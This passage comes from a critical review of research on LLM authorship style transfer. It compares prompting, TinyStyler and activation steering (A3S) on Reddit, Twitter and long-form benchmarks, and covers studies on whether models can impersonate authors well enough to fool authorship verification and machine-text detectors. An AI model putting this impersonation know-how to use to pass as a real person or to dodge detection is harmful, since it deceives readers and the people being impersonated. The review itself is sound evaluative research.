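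### Imitation prompts

A direct prompt simply asks the model to rewrite a text as if the author of the examples had written it. Other prompts have the model describe the style first. STYLL, from Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer*, has three steps:

1. Paraphrase the source text and each of the author's 16 posts in a simple, neutral style.
2. List a few adjectives that describe the author's writing.
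3. Show the model each neutral paraphrase followed by the author's real post, along with the adjectives. Then give it the neutral paraphrase of the source text to rewrite in the same way.

The first two steps can lose information. For one Reddit user, the adjectives were "clear, concise, persuasive, intelligent", which would fit thousands of people. Another comment says "that Nissa looks pretty competitive", probably about a card in a game, but the neutral paraphrase describes Nissa as a very competitive person.

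To test STYLL, Patel and colleagues rewrote 16 posts by each of 15 Reddit users in the style of each of 15 others, producing 3,600 rewrites. They then used LUAR to search for the author among 111,396 candidates. The target author ranked in the top eight for 12 to 13% of pairs when all the posts were about college football, and for at most 1% in two sets with other topics. For real posts by the target authors, the rate was 60 to 67%. STYLL was much better at hiding the source author, whose rate fell from 40–73% to at most 7%. It would therefore help a whistleblower who only wants to avoid recognition, but not a forger who needs to pass as someone else.

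Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, replace the free choice of adjectives with Biber's register analysis, which describes texts along dimensions such as narrative versus non-narrative. They expect language models to have learned this framework in training. On Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, their prompts matched or exceeded earlier ones on style and preserved meaning much better. However, their main comparison of style against meaning preservation measures style on Biber's dimensions, which favours a method that prompts the model to use them.

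Tran and colleagues added a third prompt of this kind, aspect prompting. It instructs the model to analyse the exemplar's tone, figurative language, vocabulary, structure, syntax and perspective, summarise the analysis in adjectives, and rewrite the source to match. Comparing this prompt with A3S helps separate the benefit of considering several aspects from that of steering.

### TinyStyler

TinyStyler is a model with 800 million parameters that Horvitz, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *TinyStyler*, trained to restore a text's style after a paraphrase has removed it:

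1. Take 8 million Reddit comments of at most 60 tokens. Paraphrase each one, and compute the StyleCAV embedding of the original.
2. Train the model to reproduce the original comment from the paraphrase and the embedding.
3. Use the trained model to rewrite comments by one user with another user's embedding. Generate several versions, and keep about 40,000 rewrites that score well on style and meaning.
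4. Train the model further on these rewrites, so that it can work from the source text without a paraphrase.

To imitate a new author, the user supplies the average embedding of that author's texts. Mixing this embedding with that of the source weakens the change, much as a smaller α does in steering. The model can't reproduce habits that the embedding doesn't record, which Horvitz and colleagues say probably include iambic pentameter.

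On the Reddit task, Horvitz and colleagues combined style, measured with LUAR, and meaning into one score. TinyStyler scored 0.40 on the set with randomly chosen authors, compared with 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.35 for GPT-3.5. But apart from copying the target's posts outright, no method closed more than 16% of the gap in LUAR similarity between the source and the target author on any of the three sets.

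### Scores on three benchmarks

Tran and colleagues used three sets of texts. The Reddit set has 3,600 pairs, each with a source text and a target author. The Twitter set has 1,496 pairs and uses nine of the target author's tweets as the exemplar. The long-form set has only 100 pairs because generating long texts is expensive. The table gives Towards scores, where higher means closer to the exemplar. All methods except TinyStyler use Qwen3-4B. Single-direction steering contrasts the exemplar with a neutral paraphrase.

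| Method | LUAR, Reddit | LUAR, Twitter | LUAR, long | StyleCAV, Reddit | StyleCAV, Twitter | StyleCAV, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.770 | 0.814 | 0.767 | 0.737 | 0.679 | 0.747 |
| STYLL | 0.651 | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.527 | 0.434 | 0.609 |
| Register analysis | 0.653 | 0.712 | 0.649 | 0.533 | 0.431 | 0.612 |
| Aspect prompting | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.652 | 0.478 | 0.415 | 0.601 |
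| Single-direction steering | 0.660 | 0.740 | 0.658 | 0.655 | 0.737 | 0.701 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.727 | 0.628 | 0.788 | 0.811 | 0.714 |
| A3S | 0.665 | 0.742 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.756 | 0.715 |

A3S has the highest LUAR score on all three sets, excluding direct prompting, which mostly copied, but some of its leads are tiny. On Twitter it scores 0.742, compared with 0.741 for aspect prompting and 0.740 for single-direction steering. On Reddit the highest and lowest scores differ by only 0.017.

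The methods differ much more clearly on StyleCAV. Both steering methods score far above the three prompts that describe the style, so most of the advantage over these prompts comes from steering, not from dividing the style into aspects. TinyStyler leads A3S by 0.788 to 0.678 on Reddit and by 0.811 to 0.756 on Twitter, although its training on StyleCAV embeddings probably inflates these scores. On StyleDistance, which was not used to train TinyStyler, TinyStyler leads on Reddit by only 0.885 to 0.873, and A3S leads on the other two sets.

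The table for meaning (SBERT) and length looks different. Length is the output's length divided by the source's, averaged over texts.

| Method | SBERT, Reddit | SBERT, Twitter | SBERT, long | Length, Reddit | Length, Twitter | Length, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.607 | 0.660 | 0.649 | 14.26 | 4.40 | 1.50 |
| STYLL | 0.699 | 0.738 | 0.842 | 13.01 | 3.32 | 1.30 |
| Register analysis | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.926 | 25.56 | 3.50 | 1.25 |
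| Aspect prompting | 0.662 | 0.708 | 0.916 | 17.30 | 3.11 | 1.56 |
| Single-direction steering | 0.770 | 0.707 | 0.836 | 1.58 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| TinyStyler | 0.735 | 0.746 | 0.703 | 4.40 | 2.33 | 0.32 |
| A3S | 0.821 | 0.748 | 0.863 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

Register analysis preserves meaning better than A3S on Twitter and on long texts. A3S also depends heavily on the base model. With Llama 3.2 3B, its SBERT score on Twitter was 0.551, compared with 0.689 for register analysis. On long texts, A3S and aspect prompting had nearly equal StyleCAV scores with Llama, at 0.640 and 0.638.

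The tables don't show scores for the unchanged source text, a baseline that Patel and colleagues included in their tests. Without it, we can't tell how much of each style score the source text would have received anyway.

### Copying and padding

When prompted directly, Llama mostly copied the exemplar on Reddit, and output lengths suggest that Qwen also often returned much of the exemplar instead of a rewrite. Qwen's outputs were longer relative to the source when the exemplar contained more texts. On Reddit, where the exemplar has 16 posts and the source is a single post, they were 14 times as long as the source. They were 4.4 times as long on Twitter, where the exemplar has nine tweets, and about 1.5 times as long in the long-form set, where the exemplar is a single text. ROUGE-L overlap with the exemplar was 0.37 to 0.43, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for A3S.

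The prompts that describe the style also produced very long Reddit rewrites, though with little copying. The length may be partly due to how the prompts were written. For example, the final instruction in aspect prompting is to return only the rewritten text, with no length specified. Adding a request to keep the rewrite about as long as the original would be easy and would make the comparison fairer.

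Tran and colleagues also let the models reason before answering, which didn't help. On the Reddit development data, StyleCAV fell from 0.589 to 0.442 with the register analysis prompt and by similar amounts with the other two, while SBERT rose by at most 0.025.

TinyStyler's average length ratio of 4.4 on Reddit is partly due to how short many comments are. For example, if a 10-character comment grows to 80 characters and a 200-character comment keeps its length, the average ratio is 4.5. On long texts, TinyStyler's outputs average a third of the source's length, so most of the source is missing. This is unsurprising for a model trained on comments of at most 60 tokens.

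### Which rewrites readers preferred

Because these differences in length make the scores hard to compare, Tran and colleagues also asked people to choose between TinyStyler and A3S with Qwen. Of 210 judgments on 70 of the shortest Reddit items, A3S won 114, TinyStyler won 71, and 25 were ties. A3S won 61.6% of the judgments that weren't ties (95% confidence interval 53.3 to 69.7%).

The preference is real but modest, in the setting TinyStyler was built for. Judging which author's style a text matches is hard even with real posts. Patel and colleagues showed people several posts by each of two Reddit users and asked which user had written another post. People were right 77.6% of the time, and LUAR was right 84% of the time.

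GPT-4.1 judged all 5,196 items in the three sets. Not counting ties, it chose A3S 71.2% of the time on Reddit, 80.8% on Twitter and 93.9% on long texts. The last figure probably reflects TinyStyler's missing text more than style. In a smaller sample with Llama as the base model, A3S's share on Reddit was 58%.

All these judgments compare A3S with TinyStyler. They don't show whether readers would prefer A3S to register analysis, or to single-direction steering, which has similar scores and needs far less preparation.

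### Misspellings and capitals

The published examples suggest that A3S often imitates an author by misspelling words and changing capitalization. In one, the source is a patient explanation of a football move, and the target author leaves the apostrophes out of words like "doesnt" and "hes". A3S's rewrite drops the capitals and nearly all the punctuation, but it also contains "exat", "mater" and "gess", and the printed part of the target author's exemplar has no misspellings of that kind. The rewrite keeps the source's order of argument and most of its sentence structure.

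The rival systems' best outputs are similar. In examples from Patel and colleagues, STYLL writes in capitals for a user who does so and adds dashes for another. TinyStyler's informal versions of famous lines use lower-case letters, "gotta" and a sad face. One of these versions changes the question "is mayonnaise an instrument?" into a statement that mayonnaise is an instrument.

Simple rules can make many of these changes without a language model. Patel and colleagues wrote a program that matches the target author's capitals, contractions, end punctuation and emojis, and replaces words with synonyms the author uses. On their set of random authors, the program scored 0.32 for style and meaning combined, while STYLL scored 0.23 with GPT-3 and 0.34 with the language model BLOOM. STYLL did better than the program on the other two sets. Tran and colleagues didn't compare A3S with a program like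 this. That comparison would show how much of the StyleCAV gain goes beyond typing habits.

### Formality as a control

If A3S works because it captures several aspects of style, its advantage should shrink when the target is a single attribute. Tran and colleagues tested this by rewriting sentences from Yahoo Answers to be more formal or less formal, using 16 sentences with the desired formality as the exemplar.

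| Method | StyleCAV, to informal | SBERT, to informal | StyleCAV, to formal | SBERT, to formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register analysis, Llama | 0.473 | 0.601 | 0.623 | 0.600 |
| Aspect prompting, Llama | 0.421 | 0.533 | 0.660 | 0.516 |
| TinyStyler | 0.872 | 0.713 | 0.880 | 0.685 |
| A3S, Llama | 0.772 | 0.604 | 0.568 | 0.497 |
| A3S, Qwen | 0.707 | 0.775 | 0.627 | 0.732 |

TinyStyler led on style in both directions, and GPT-4.1 chose A3S 50% of the time and TinyStyler 45%. A3S no longer had an advantage over TinyStyler, as Tran and colleagues predicted. But the sentences are also short, which suits TinyStyler's training, so the number of aspects may not be the reason.

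Tran and colleagues' claim that A3S still outperforms the prompts is only partly true. With Llama as the base model and a formal target, aspect prompting did better than A3S on both measures in the table. A3S was better at making text informal than formal, while the two prompts were better at making it formal. This would make sense if the A3S vector mainly pushes the model away from its usual tidy prose, which helps when the target author writes untidily.

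Horvitz and colleagues had people rate rewrites for the same kind of task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 0.91 on a combined measure of formality, meaning and fluency, and TinyStyler scored 0.71. A large model with an ordinary prompt may therefore be a much stronger baseline than the prompted models in the table.

### What a new author costs

These are Tran and colleagues' figures for using Qwen to rewrite one text by a new author, on the Reddit development data. Both steering methods search for the best strength.

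| Method | Model calls | Prompt tokens | Output tokens | StyleCAV | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register analysis | 3 | 8,107 | 2,180 | 0.589 | 0.797 |
| Single-direction steering | 11.5 | 57,006 | 11,351 | 0.712 | 0.801 |
| A3S | 23.4 | 348,434 | 57,300 | 0.756 | 0.848 |

A3S raises StyleCAV from 0.712 to 0.756 but uses six times as many prompt tokens as single-direction steering. Nearly all of these tokens go to writing the 16 reversed versions of the exemplar, which is done once per author. Each later text needs about seven model calls and roughly 500 prompt tokens. On these figures, A3S would use fewer prompt tokens in total than register analysis after about 46 texts, or later if the user also saved and reused the description of the author's register.

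The token counts for A3S look too high. They come to about 21,700 prompt tokens and 3,500 output tokens for each of the 16 rewrites, but 16 Reddit posts average about 500 tokens in total, and Tran and colleagues limit each output to 256 tokens. If a rewrite takes about 600 prompt tokens, preparing a new author takes about 10,000, and A3S would use fewer tokens overall than register analysis after one or two texts. The published figures may cover more than the rewrites for one author.

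Steering also requires access to the model's activations. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use it at any price.

### Prompting larger models

Tran and colleagues tested steering and prompting only on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), Wang and colleagues tested prompting on six larger models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model received a summary of a text and five other texts by the same author, and had to write the text as that author would. The 400 authors were journalists, office workers, bloggers and Reddit users.

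The table shows how often a classifier put the right author among its top five guesses for Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitations and for the authors' real texts. The last column shows how often a detector of machine-written text labeled the imitations as human-written.

| Genre | No examples | Five examples | Real texts | Accepted as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% | 20.5% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% | 54.3% |
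| Reddit posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% | 20.8% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% | 18.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate people's style in news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. The success on news mostly reflects topic, since the classifier identified the right journalist 87.7% of the time even when Gemini had seen none of their writing. Examples of a person's writing helped most with email, where they doubled the score. They also raised the score on Reddit, but it remained far below the score for real posts.

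Giving the models ten examples instead of two changed little. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations harder to recognise. For emails, the top-five rate fell from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples on a single topic show too little of the author's range. Adding the opening words of the real text to the prompt made the detector accept more of the imitations as human, but had mixed effects on the other measures.

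More elaborate instructions may not be enough either. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) tested a plain request, a prompt the model wrote for itself, a prompt that gave it the role of an expert mimic, and a prompt that asked it to explore several lines of reasoning. None of these evaded the software that checks whether two texts have the same author.

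Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six widely used models available in January 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus and two versions of GPT 5.2. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with an unusually consistent style and used two prompts, one with minimal instructions and the other with detailed advice on what to imitate. An imitation succeeded if the cosine distance between its LUAR embedding and that of the reviewer's own text was less than 0.265. The average distance is 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people.

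Most of the models imitated the reviewers poorly. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the examples far more than human authors repeat themselves. The small Llama model did the same, so using a larger model doesn't necessarily prevent copying. Most models' imitations were also separate from the reviewers' real texts in the embedding space, which suggests that each model's usual wording persisted. Reviewers with a more consistent style were easier to imitate, but a distinctive style made no reliable difference.

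Gupta and Ishihara got these results with quick, simple prompting, which they chose because they expect most impostors to avoid extra work. They cite a study of more strategic attacks with open models, in which the generated text passed as the target author's in up to 78% of cases.

None of these studies steered a large model toward an individual author, so they don't show how steering compares with prompting the strongest models. Steering might help where the prompted models failed, but tests on small models may exaggerate its advantage, as they did in the summarisation experiments by Braun and colleagues. A direct test would use a large open model, the same authors for both methods, and a prompt that limits length and forbids copying. It should also test the two methods combined.
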